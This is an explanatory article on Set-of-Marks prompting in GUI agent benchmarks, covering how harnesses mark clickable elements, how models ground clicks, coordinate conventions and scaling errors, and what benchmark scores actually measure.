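# Set-of-Marks prompting in GUI agent benchmarks: how it works and what its scores measure

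## What does a GUI agent have to do, and why is pointing a separate problem?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a graphical user interface (GUI) by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A user types a request such as "save this letter as a PDF", and the agent works through windows, menus and buttons until the file is saved. Its model is usually multimodal, meaning it accepts images as well as text. *Large Language Model-Powered GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, says these agents are appealing because scripts needed repair whenever a layout changed and programming interfaces helped only with software that had them. An agent that works through the screen can in principle use any program a person can, including old and closed ones.

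In Set-of-Marks prompting, software draws numbered marks on the clickable parts of a screenshot, and the model names a number instead of giving a position on the screen. Many published scores for GUI agents come from tests that use this method, but many others come from tests in which the model gives positions. Knowing what happens in a single step helps explain how this difference affects a score.

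### One step of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who let the company's Claude models control a desktop, gives an example in which a user asks for a picture of a cat to be saved to the desktop. The developer's program sends this request to the model and, when the model asks for one, a screenshot. The model replies that it will open the web browser to find a picture, and requests a left click at the point [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. Because the model cannot move a mouse itself, the program performs the click on a dedicated computer, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This cycle, which Anthropic calls the "agent loop", repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

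Google documents much the same cycle for its Gemini models, but their coordinates are positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid that covers the screen whatever its real size. In Google's example, the model clicks a search box at x = 450, y = 120. In the 1440 by 900 window of Google's sample code, the program has to convert this position to the pixel (648, 108). A program that treated the original numbers as pixels would click 198 pixels too far to the left, and the model would seem unable to find the search box. A model's coordinate convention is the image size, scale, axis order and text format it uses to write points. These conventions vary enough that *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark on clinical software, has separate parsing rules for different models.

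*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which covers only part of that state (a screenshot leaves out whatever is behind the front window). The agent issues an action *a*ₜ, which puts the computer into state *s*ₜ₊₁ and produces the observation *o*ₜ₊₁. At the end, a reward function scores the outcome from 0 to 1. In the paper's experiments, the loop ended when the agent declared the task done or impossible, or after 15 steps, so even a harmless misplaced click used up one of the available steps.

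### Planning and grounding

Suppose a letter is open in a word processor, and the Save button fills the rectangle from (1700, 40) to (1760, 64) on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The model correctly decides to click Save but gives the point (1730, 78), which is 14 pixels below the button, so the click lands on whatever is there instead. Deciding what to do next is called planning, and finding the place on the screen that "Save" refers to is called grounding.

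In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) built this separation into a web agent called SeeAct. They treat an action as a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*) of the element to act on, the operation (click, type, select) and a value, such as the text to type. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, first describes its action in ordinary words, and software then has to turn the words into the triple. Simple text parsing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well. The element is harder to recover, because a good description of a button does not locate it among the roughly 500 to 600 elements that a page in their test data contains on average.

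They then measured planning separately from grounding by having human annotators read the model's descriptions of actions and carry them out as they understood them. With this help, GPT-4V completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites. The best automatic grounding method scored 20 to 30% lower with the same kind of plan.

Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024) gave agents the plan as step-by-step instructions in *Spider2-V*, a benchmark on professional data software. This raised the best success rate only from 14.0% to 16.2%, and they blame poor grounding for the remaining failures. That is plausible, but the problem can't be only a matter of coordinates, because the vision models in their main experiments already had numbered marks to choose from. Xie and colleagues found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed runs, often beside comments in which the model had set out the correct steps. A misplaced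 click in a failed run need not have caused the failure, but they also describe how one error leads to another, with agents missing the same target until the steps run out, or opening a stray window and never getting back. The pattern has continued since GPT-4V. *D-GARA* (2025), a test of agents under unexpected interruptions, reports that Gemini 2.5 often chose the right action but the wrong place.

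### What the model receives

How much pointing a model has to do depends on what the tester gives it. Xie and colleagues compared four input formats in OSWorld. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark on video and audio editing, calls OSWorld's style of prompt the de facto standard for desktop agents. For the Save button, the four formats work as follows.

| What the model receives | How it names the Save button |
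|---|---|
| Raw screenshot | A point judged from the picture, such as (1730, 52) |
| Accessibility tree, as text | A point worked out from the listed position and size, or on some benchmarks the list entry itself |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | A point, with both the picture and the listed numbers to go by |
| Marked screenshot | The label on the button, such as 14 |

The raw screenshot is the input closest to what a person sees. It requires coordinate output, in which the model gives an action's target as a point (x, y), and the model must find that point from the image alone.

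The accessibility tree is the operating system's or browser's structured list of interface elements, with their roles, names and positions, provided for assistive software such as screen readers. On a full desktop it can run to millions of tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text, so Xie and colleagues filtered it and kept the tag, name, text, position and size of each remaining element. Grounding then requires only reading and arithmetic. If the entry for Save gives a top left corner at (1700, 40) and a size of 60 by 24, the model can add half the width and half the height to get the button's center, (1730, 52), without a screenshot. In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) removed the arithmetic by letting the model choose an element from the list.

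When the model gets both a screenshot and a text list of each element's position and size, it can match what it finds in the picture to the numbers in the list. With a marked screenshot, the model doesn't give a position, because the software records where each numbered box is and does the clicking. Xie and colleagues also gave the model a text list of the marked elements, with each mark's number in place of position and size, so their marked format is partly text.

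A model's interface in a test is the combination of what the model receives and how it must identify its target. The interface can use marks, coordinates, or text from the accessibility tree.

### Scoring a click and scoring a task

A grounding benchmark tests single clicks on still screenshots. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 1,581 instructions, each with its own high-resolution screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. Each instruction says what to click, so the model has almost no planning to do. An answer is correct if the model's point falls inside the target's box. The 14-pixel miss in the Save example would score zero, the same as a click in the opposite corner. Targets cover 0.07% of the image on average, which on a 1920 by 1080 screen would be a square about 38 pixels wide.

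A task benchmark has the agent carry out whole tasks in a live environment and scores the final state. OSWorld (Xie et al.) has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, in applications including a browser, office programs, a mail client and an image editor. Scripts check the state of the machine afterwards, such as whether a particular shop's cookies are gone from the browser. AndroidWorld, from Google, has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. It varies the names, dates and texts from run to run and checks the state of the device, such as whether the calendar has the right event.

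Accuracy on single clicks doesn't translate directly into success on whole tasks. Medium-difficulty tasks in Spider2-V take 9.6 actions on average. If an agent got each action right 90% of the time, independently, and could never recover from a miss, it would get ten in a row right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Real agents can recover because they get a new screenshot after each miss. They can also avoid pointing. Ctrl+S saves a letter from the keyboard, and one agent in OSWorld, told to cut a video clip with the image editor GIMP, ran a command-line tool instead. A good task score therefore may not reflect good grounding.

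### Harness and elicitation

The harness is everything that surrounds the model in such a test: the prompt, the interface, the record of earlier steps, the parser that turns replies into actions, and the step limit. Some sources use the term differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, or scaffold, which enables a model to act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that practitioners also confuse these words. According to Anthropic, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

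The harness can affect an agent's score a good deal. Rawles and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on AndroidWorld with the accessibility tree as input. It completed 19.8% of tasks with a minimal prompt, and 30.6% when the harness added guidelines and had the model review the effect of each action. The harness also affects much stronger models. In *GoldiBench* (2026), a benchmark on professional editing software, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 failed 16 times in GIMP at one level of the test. In 13 of those failures, it ended with a reply that OSWorld's parser rejects and then applied its edit a second time. Limiting the model to one action per step raised its success rate in the drawing program Inkscape from 75% to 90% but lowered it in GIMP from 84% to 30%.

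Elicitation is the set of choices an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants test scores to reflect what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, because people who deploy, modify or steal the model may well do that work. Its guidelines, which it describes as informed guesses, sort failures by how easily an evaluator could remove them. "Spurious" failures, which the evaluator should fix, come from problems such as a prompt with the wrong syntax for a tool. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others.

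Bad pointing can involve a spurious failure, a real limitation or a tradeoff. If a harness reads grid positions as pixels, the resulting failures are spurious. A model that misses small buttons even when the harness reads its coordinates correctly has a real limitation. Marks may get around that limitation when the target has a mark, but they don't help when it has none, so they look most like a tradeoff. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a badly chosen interface, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

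### Why testers turned to marks

In 2023 and 2024, the models that were best at planning were bad at pointing. Zheng and colleagues, writing in January 2024, called GPT-4V the most advanced publicly available multimodal model. Outside researchers could reach it only through its maker's service, so they could not simply retrain it to point. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, trained models such as CogAgent and SeeClick on images labeled with coordinates until the models could write a target's position as text. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes prompting commercial models and training open ones as parallel lines of work.

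The programmer Simon Willison wrote in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had been unable to provide coordinates on a screenshot, and that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. "Unable" is a bit strong, since Xie and colleagues had already got coordinates from such models on raw screenshots, though most were poor. Numbered marks were still an easy way around the problem for anyone testing how well a closed model planned, because they required only an altered screenshot and a few lines of prompt, with no training.

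The practice has continued since those models. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, supports three coordinate systems. For models that "do not support coordinate output", it accepts a label such as B, and the software clicks the centre of the element with that label.

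## How does Set-of-Marks turn a screenshot into a choice among numbers?

The method comes from research on photographs. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (October 2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues wanted GPT-4V to pick out particular objects in a picture, such as the laptop behind a beer bottle. The model interpreted pictures well but could hardly give accurate coordinates, even for something as plain as a dog, so they proposed changing the picture instead of the model.

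A multimodal model *F* takes an image *I* and a text *T*ⁱ, and writes a text *T*ᵒ:

*T*ᵒ = *F*(*I*, *T*ⁱ)

Set-of-Marks replaces only the image:

*T*ᵒ = *F*(SoM(*I*), *T*ⁱ)

SoM(*I*) is a copy of the image *I* on which software has drawn a mark over each of *K* regions. The software keeps a list that pairs each region with its mark. If the model's answer contains the number 9, for example, the software looks up the region marked 9 and gets the object's exact outline, so the model doesn't have to describe it.

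The model must be able to read a mark in the picture and write it in its answer. Yang and colleagues call these properties "interpretable" and "speakable". Earlier researchers had drawn red circles and arrows on images to direct a model to one or a few objects, but one arrow among twenty is hard to refer to in words. Numbers and letters are easy to write and take up little space.

### Where each label goes

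To divide a photograph into regions, Yang and colleagues used segmentation models, which assign the pixels of an image to objects or parts of objects. One of these is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The obvious next step is to put each label at the center of its region, but this goes wrong when regions overlap. If a dialog box has an OK button in the middle, the two labels land on the same spot. Their mark allocation algorithm avoids this in four steps:

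1. Sort the regions by area, from smallest to largest.
2. From each region, remove the pixels that smaller regions already cover.
3. For every pixel that remains, compute the distance to the nearest edge of the remaining area. This computation is a distance transform.
4. Put the label where that distance is greatest.

In symbols, region *r*ₖ first shrinks to *r*′ₖ = *r*ₖ \ (*r*₁ ∪ … ∪ *r*ₖ₋₁). Its label goes at the point *p* in *r*′ₖ with the largest distance *D*(*p*) to the edge, which is the center of the largest circle that fits inside *r*′ₖ. In the dialog box, the OK button is labeled first because it is smaller, and the dialog box's label goes in the widest clear space around the button. If a label would hide a very small region, it goes just outside, and GPT-4V could usually still connect the two.

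The algorithm prevents collisions, but the model can still connect a label with the wrong object. In one photograph of a person wearing a backpack, GPT-4V gave the backpack's number when asked for the person, because the backpack's label sat on the upper part of the person's body.

### The test on photographs

The best-known result in the paper comes from RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. The model has to find the object, and its answer counts as correct if the area its box shares with a box that a person drew is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. GPT-4V scored 25.7% when it wrote the box's coordinates itself and 86.4% when it chose a numbered region.

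The sample was small, at 100 images with 177 objects, because GPT-4V did not yet have an API and the researchers had to submit each image by hand through ChatGPT. A difference of about 61 points is still far too large to be due to chance. The paper's claim that GPT-4V with marks beat specialized models is weaker. The best of those models, Grounding DINO, scored 86.1% on the full validation set, and a lead of 0.3 points on 177 objects is too small to show that GPT-4V was better.

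The two GPT-4V scores also measure different tasks. With marks, a segmentation model called MaskDINO had already outlined the objects, so GPT-4V only had to choose among them. Without marks, GPT-4V had to write a box of about the right size and position, which is harder than clicking. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 40 pixels too far right. The overlap is 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43, so the answer fails, though a click at the center of the model's box would have hit the object. The 25.7% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4V would have hit a button.

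Yang and colleagues also tried some examples on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and found that both could hardly interpret the marks. They offer two guesses about why GPT-4V could, though they say they have no facts about the model to support either. Scale may explain it, since they believed GPT-4V and its training data to be far larger. The training data may also have included many figures and charts with labeled parts, from which a model could learn to connect a label with the thing next to it.

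LLaVA-1.5, whose training had included data from similar tasks, was much better than GPT-4V at writing coordinates, scoring 63.3% on the same RefCOCOg sample. So in 2023 the closed model was better at using marks and the open one at writing boxes, and being good at one didn't make a model good at the other. The gap between open and closed models in reading marks has since narrowed. *GPTNT* tested models on 665 short instructions, such as clicking the green button, each with a marked image. The open model Qwen3.5 (27B) chose the right mark 76.8% of the time, compared with 80.4% to 83.9% for three closed models. Another open model, InternVL 3.5, scored 53.7%.

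### The same method on a screen

On a screen, the regions are buttons, links, icons and text fields, and the answer has to lead to a click. Suppose an agent has to press Submit on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The harness does the following:

1. It collects candidate regions, the parts of the screen that will get a mark. One is the Submit button, whose box starts at (1180, 640) and measures 120 by 40 pixels.
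2. It filters out duplicates and boxes that nobody could usefully click.
3. It numbers the remaining boxes and stores their positions. Submit becomes box 17.
4. It draws the boxes and their numbers on a copy of the screenshot.
5. It may add a legend, a text list with entries such as "17: button, Submit".
6. It sends the marked screenshot, the task and any legend to the model, which replies "click 17".
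7. It extracts the number from the reply.
8. It looks up box 17, computes the center as (1180 + 120/2, 640 + 40/2) = (1240, 660), and clicks there.

The model never writes the coordinates 1240 or 660, so it can't miss the button by a few pixels, and the coordinate convention doesn't matter. If the model's service shrinks the screenshot to half its size, the button is still number 17 and the harness still has its full-size position, so the model only needs the number to stay legible.

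The model can click only where the harness has put a mark, and if it misreads a number, the harness clicks the middle of a different element. After each click, the harness takes a new screenshot and renumbers the elements, so the number 17 may refer to a different element, such as a menu, in the next step.

### Finding the candidate regions

On the web, the harness can read the regions from the page. A browser keeps the page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and tracks each one's position on the screen. *WebVoyager* (2024), an agent for live websites, used a script called GPT-4V-ACT that selects interactive elements by their type and draws a numbered box around each. The script is fast because it follows fixed rules and needs no detection model.

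A page can have hundreds of elements, so some harnesses shorten the list before drawing any marks. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in the marked version of SeeAct, the web agent from Zheng and colleagues. A smaller model, trained on the same dataset that supplied the test, picked the 50 elements most relevant to the user's task, and the marks came from that selection. Because this filter uses the task, it makes part of the choice before GPT-4V gets the screenshot.

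Desktop programs have no page source, but many provide an accessibility tree. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues used this tree instead of the original method's segmentation models to find the boxes of all clickable buttons. The quality of the boxes depended on how well each program supported accessibility software, and some were misleading.

If neither source is available, the harness has to find the elements from the pixels. OmniParser, a tool from Microsoft, does this with an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns rectangles around the things it was trained to find. Training one requires many images with known correct rectangles. Lu and colleagues got these without hand-labeling by sampling 100,000 URLs of popular web pages and reading the boxes of the interactive elements from each page's DOM, which gave them about 67,000 labeled screenshots. They then trained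 a YOLOv8 detector on these. The detector needs only a screenshot as input, and they found that it also worked well on phone screens, although it was trained on web pages.

The detector finds icons and buttons, while optical character recognition (OCR) finds text. Because the two often find the same element, OmniParser merges their results and removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%.

Singh, Singh and Khanna (2025), in *TRISHUL*, avoided training a detector. Their system places points across the screenshot and has SAM outline whatever lies at each one, while the program EasyOCR finds the text. SAM learned to outline objects in general and has no notion of what a user can click, so the raw result is cluttered with overlaps and false detections. Most of the work is then in the filtering rules:

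- Remove short strings that OCR tends to produce when it mistakes an icon for text, such as "@", "88" or "15J".
- Remove icon boxes that lie inside or across a text box.
- Keep an icon only if its sides have a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so that it is roughly square.
- Remove an icon or button box if more than 60% of its own area lies inside another icon or text box.

The 60% rule divides the shared area by the area of the smaller candidate, which matters for nested elements. A 20-by-20-pixel icon inside a 200-by-40 button shares only 5% of the area the two cover together, so an ordinary overlap test, which divides by that combined area, would keep both. The 60% rule gives the icon a score of 100%, because all of it lies inside the button, and removes it. Such rules also have drawbacks, since the requirement that icons be square could discard a long slider that has no text on it.

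TRISHUL also uses the large boxes that SAM finds, such as a sidebar or a toolbar. It scores each box by the number of small elements it holds relative to its size, with an adjustment for elements that cross its border, and keeps the best ones. The model first chooses one of these large regions and then an element inside it, so it has fewer marks to choose among in the second step. If it chooses a region that doesn't contain the target, it can't select the target. On ScreenSpot, an older benchmark of single clicks, the chosen region contained the target 93% of the time with GPT-4o and 82% with GPT-4V.

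### Drawing the marks

A mark should not look like something already on the screen. Yang and colleagues advise against using numbers on a page of arithmetic or letters on a document, and they leave automating this choice to later work. GPTNT marks the parts of its bomb with letters, which distinguishes the marks from the numerals in the game. On an ordinary desktop, neither numbers nor letters are entirely safe, because a calendar or spreadsheet contains many of both.

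Most GUI harnesses put the label at a corner of the box rather than at the point the distance transform would choose. A number in the middle of a button would cover the word or icon that identifies it. Zheng and colleagues placed the label at the bottom left, TRISHUL uses the top left or bottom left, and OmniParser looks for a position where the label overlaps other boxes as little as possible. The prompt can also give the label's position. An agent prompt in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator(PAE)* (2024) states that each label is in the top left corner of its element. Without that information, a number between two adjacent buttons could belong to either.

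Colors can help the model match a label with its box, but they also add clutter. TRISHUL gives each icon's box and number the same color. WebVoyager tested several colors and found that black alone led to more successful tasks. Zheng and colleagues used red boxes with white numbers on a black background.

Designers also choose how much to draw. On photographs, Yang and colleagues marked each region with a number and a colored mask. When they added a box, the share of phrases that GPT-4V matched to the right region rose from 84.4% to 89.2% on a sample of 100 images. On a crowded screen, though, extra marks can add clutter. To reduce it, TRISHUL draws red boxes around text but leaves out their numbers, so the model has to get those numbers from the accompanying list.

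Marks always cover part of the screenshot, so some harnesses keep an unmarked copy. In *GPT-4V in Wonderland*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) sent GPT-4V both the original phone screenshot and the marked one. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent tests websites that other models have written, gives the agent a marked screenshot for choosing its actions. To compare an element before and after a change, the agent uses tools that crop the element from the clean, high-resolution screenshots.

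*Beyond Binary* (2026) uses only one mark per picture. It judges clicks that a model has already proposed, drawing a red circle with a radius of 25 pixels at the intended point on a separate copy of the screenshot for each one. This prevents confusion among marks, but it can't replace numbering in an agent because the point has to be chosen before the circle is drawn.

### Adding a legend

In the original experiments on photographs, the text accompanying the image didn't describe what each mark referred to, but GUI harnesses often provide this information. WebVoyager lists each element's text, its type and sometimes the comment that web developers write for screen readers. A harness that works from pixels doesn't have these details, so OmniParser generates them. OCR supplies the words for text boxes, and a small captioning model describes what each icon probably does, turning "a grey and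 white image of a gear wheel" into "Settings".

Lu and colleagues tested how much the descriptions help. They wrote 112 tasks, such as clicking on "settings", for marked screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. Every target had a mark, so GPT-4V only had to name the right number.

| Boxes on the screen | Correct without descriptions | Correct with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
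| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All tasks | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The descriptions help a lot, but the test probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Lu and colleagues trained the captioning model on about 7,000 icons from ScreenSpot, with descriptions written by GPT-4o, and also took the screenshots for the 112 tasks from ScreenSpot. The training data may therefore have included some of the icons in the test. The model's descriptions could be less accurate on unfamiliar software.

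A legend also changes the task, because if it contains "17: button, Submit", the model can find the word in the list and copy the number without using the picture. Two harnesses can therefore both report results "with Set-of-Marks" even though one requires the model to recognize an icon by its looks and the other lets it search a list for a name.

### Reading the answer

The harness can extract the number from a reply only if the model writes it in a predictable form. OmniParser's prompt specifies a brief analysis followed by the words "Box with label ID" and the number in brackets. Other harnesses specify a small structured record with separate fields for the action type and the element.

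Agents can also use the numbers to scroll and drag. In the PAE prompt, the agent scrolls the whole window by default, but it can give an element's number to scroll the area around that element, and the harness moves the mouse there before scrolling. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build programs by dragging blocks in Scratch, a children's programming tool. An agent can specify a drag with one number for where it starts and another for where it ends.

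A good answer format also covers cases where no number fits. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4V the marks as a multiple-choice question with an option for no match. The model can then reject a list that lacks the right element, but this option doesn't help it reach that element. *See, Plan, Snap* lets the agent give x and y coordinates instead, but prompts it to prefer a number when the element has one. A score from such a harness mixes results from the two interfaces unless the evaluator records how often the agent used each.

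### Phones, websites and desktops

GUI researchers adopted marks quickly. Yan and colleagues, who included the original paper's first author, Jianwei Yang, published their phone agent in November 2023, a month after that paper. They had first asked GPT-4V for coordinates and found that it could identify roughly where to tap but gave inaccurate coordinates. They then ran two small tests on iPhone screens, with 55 instructions each. GPT-4V described a correct action in words for 90.9% of the instructions in the first test, and chose a mark in the right place for 74.5% in the second. Because the tests used different instructions, the difference is only a rough indication of how often GPT-4V could plan a correct action but not choose the right mark.

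The iPhone marks came from an interactive version of SAM, in which a person guides the segmentation. That works for 55 screenshots but not for an agent that has to work alone, so for Android screens Yan and colleagues used OCR and IconNet, a detector that recognizes 96 types of icon. *Android in the Zoo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tagged phone screens the same way and compared the tagged screenshots with a plain text description of the elements. The tagged screenshots generally gave better results with the three closed models tested.

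Web agents followed in January 2024 with SeeAct and WebVoyager, and OSWorld brought marks to the desktop that April. Each kind of device then needed its own source of boxes. OmniParser, released in August, was meant to end this dependence by working from the screen image on every device. This was closer to the original method, in which Yang and colleagues used only pixels.

Marks are still used with the newest models, but for a different reason. Yan and colleagues used them because GPT-4V gave bad coordinates. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on games and websites that keep changing while the model thinks. It gave all of them screenshots with marks, along with a description of each element and the actions it supports, so that trouble with grounding would not obscure how well the models decide under time pressure.

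## Is it true that closed models cannot output screen coordinates?

Current closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can output screen coordinates. All three companies document how to get click coordinates, and in a 2026 test several of these models placed a point within about a pixel of its target. The claim was close to true of GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

Some benchmark builders still get poor results when they ask closed models for coordinates. The developer may never have trained the model to point, or the model may point well only through its native interface, the one its developer trained it to use or documented. The model may also give the right position but the harness may parse it incorrectly, which METR would call a spurious failure. Builders who switch to marks because of such parsing errors are attributing a weakness to the model that it doesn't have.

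### GPT-4V and GPT-4o

Yang and colleagues' figure of 25.7% for GPT-4V was for drawing boxes around objects in photographs, but researchers who tested clicks on screens also got poor results. In *AgentStudio*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled about 18,000 screenshot-instruction pairs, each calling for a single step, and asked models for the coordinates of the element to click. They report that general-purpose models of the time struggled to give exact coordinates and that the errors built up over tasks with several steps. Accuracy fell as screen resolution rose, so phones were easier than websites or desktops.

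GPT-4o hit 0.8% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of single clicks in professional software, according to results listed in *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), a paper that introduces an open model for pointing. That is about eleven times the rate for random clicks, which would hit about 0.07% of targets.

GPT-4o could still roughly locate things on the screen. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on setting a control to an exact value, such as moving a slider to a given position. In one experiment, GPT-4o first described the control and then gave the coordinates of a box around the place to act. With those boxes as hints, the success rate of another closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose by 14.9 percentage points. A rough location can evidently help a model that points badly, even if it isn't precise enough for a click.

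Harness errors could have produced part of this pattern. When a service shrinks a large screenshot before the model receives it, small buttons lose detail, and the model's coordinates may refer to the shrunken copy. If the harness doesn't scale those coordinates back up, clicks miss by more on larger screens. Still, several groups with separate harnesses found the same weakness, including Yan and colleagues on phones, and it is unlikely that all of them misinterpreted correct coordinates.

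### How closed models learned to point

Anthropic released computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with its Computer-Using Agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with more advanced reasoning. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as clicking and typing at image coordinates. OpenAI's agent could operate a screen by clicking on it, which suggests that GPT-4o's vision was not the main obstacle.

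Google had also trained its Gemini models to write points and boxes, though many developers didn't notice. The blogger andersonbcdefg, who works on computer-use models, attributes this to Google's odd choice to have the models write y before x, so developers who expect the usual order get the wrong locations. In October 2025 Google offered a dedicated model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but the ability soon moved into its general models. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, later listed Gemini 3 Flash beside the dedicated model. By 2026, according to Orgo's *Gemini computer use*, Google was recommending Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use and had set a July shutdown date for the dedicated model.

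Scores rose accordingly, from 0.8% for GPT-4o to 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in the same ScreenSpot-Pro results. The open model that *POINTS-GUI-G* introduces scores 59.9%, but it has only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about open models in general.

Results on whole tasks show a similar change. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without marks on more than 200 tasks in 34 phone apps, so every model had to write its own coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 40.1%, ahead of the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 36.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each task had succeeded, which could have favored its own runs. A comparison with human judgments found that 96.0% of its judgments were correct on the simpler tasks and 89.7% on those where the steps mattered as well as the final screen. Judging errors could therefore explain a lead of about three points,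 but a model that couldn't output coordinates would not be near the top.

### What the current models can do

Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the models that support its computer use tool. In earlier versions of the tool, the developer had to declare the display's width and height, and wrong values shifted every click. The current version does not accept those settings, and click coordinates always refer to the screenshots that the developer's program sends back.

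OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted its ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In a code example for this model, OpenAI gives it a Python environment with PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse, and tells it to use screenshot coordinates. The model clicks by writing a line of code containing the position. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. Google's models use the 1000 by 1000 grid from the search-box example.

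Gemini 3 Pro's ScreenSpot-Pro score is older than all of these models. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) provide more direct evidence about the newer generations in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, which reports on about 187,000 requests to 12 vision-language models (VLMs). To check coordinates, they placed one black dot at known positions in a 1600 by 1000 pixel image and asked for its center. GPT-5.4 was off by at most 1.4 pixels. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 were off by about one pixel, whether they answered in pixels or on a scale from 0 to 1000.

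A dot on an empty background is very easy to find, so this test only shows that the models can write down a position accurately once they know what to point at. In the harder main experiments, the models received a picture of a symbol and had to give the center of every copy in a larger image that also contained similar-looking symbols. A point counted as correct if it lay within half a symbol's width of the center. When the symbols were large enough to recognize, Claude Opus 5.5 could find about nine in ten targets in one reply with about 130 targets in the image. GPT-6.1 could do the same with more than 300 targets, and Gemini 4 with more than 40.

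The study tested symbols rather than buttons, and it did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two probably point at least as well as slightly older or smaller models from the same makers.

### What a coordinate convention has to settle

A harness clicks the right point only if it reads the model's coordinates on the scale the model used. Suppose the target is at the center of a 1920 by 1080 screen, at pixel (960, 540). A model that works in pixels should write [960, 540]. On a grid from 0 to 1000, the same point is [500, 500], and on a scale from 0 to 1 it is [0.5, 0.5]. To convert from the grid to pixels, the harness multiplies *x* by 1920/1000 and *y* by 1080/1000. If it skips this step, the click lands at pixel (500, 500), 460 pixels to the left of the target and 40 above it. Browserless, a company that hosts browsers for automated agents, says skipping this conversion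 is the most common mistake when developers move a program from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to Gemini.

Whether a model is open or closed doesn't determine which coordinate scale it uses. *MedSPOT* interprets the coordinates from both GPT-5 and the open Gemma 3 as pixels. It uses a scale from 0 to 1000 for the open models Qwen3-VL, SeeClick and CogAgent, and a scale from 0 to 1 for UGround and AGUVIS, which are also open. Rounding to the 0 to 1000 scale loses little accuracy. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, one step is 1.92 pixels across and 1.08 pixels down, so rounding moves a point by about a pixel at most.

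The coordinates a model returns may also refer to a resized copy of the screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude returns pixel positions in the image after Anthropic's service has resized it. For models on the company's standard tier, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may not use more than 1,568 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The service therefore shrinks a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. The center of the resized image is at about (728, 410). A harness that clicks at those coordinates on the full-size screen misses the center by 232 pixels horizontally and 130 vertically.

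A developer who knows about the side-length limit but not the token limit would assume that the image had shrunk to 1568 by 882. The harness would then multiply the model's coordinates by 1920/1568 instead of 1920/1456. The table gives the results of this and the other errors, assuming that the model has located the target perfectly.

| What the harness does wrong | The model's answer | Where the click lands | Distance from the target |
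|---|---|---|---|
| Reads grid positions as pixels | [500, 500] | (500, 500) | 460 left, 40 above |
| Reads pixels as grid positions | [960, 540] | (1843, 583) | 883 right, 43 below |
| Reads a 0 to 1 scale as pixels | [0.5, 0.5] | Top left corner | About 960 left, 540 above |
| Ignores the resizing to 1456 by 819 | [728, 410] | (728, 410) | 232 left, 130 above |
| Assumes resizing to 1568 by 882 | [728, 410] | (891, 502) | 69 left, 38 above |

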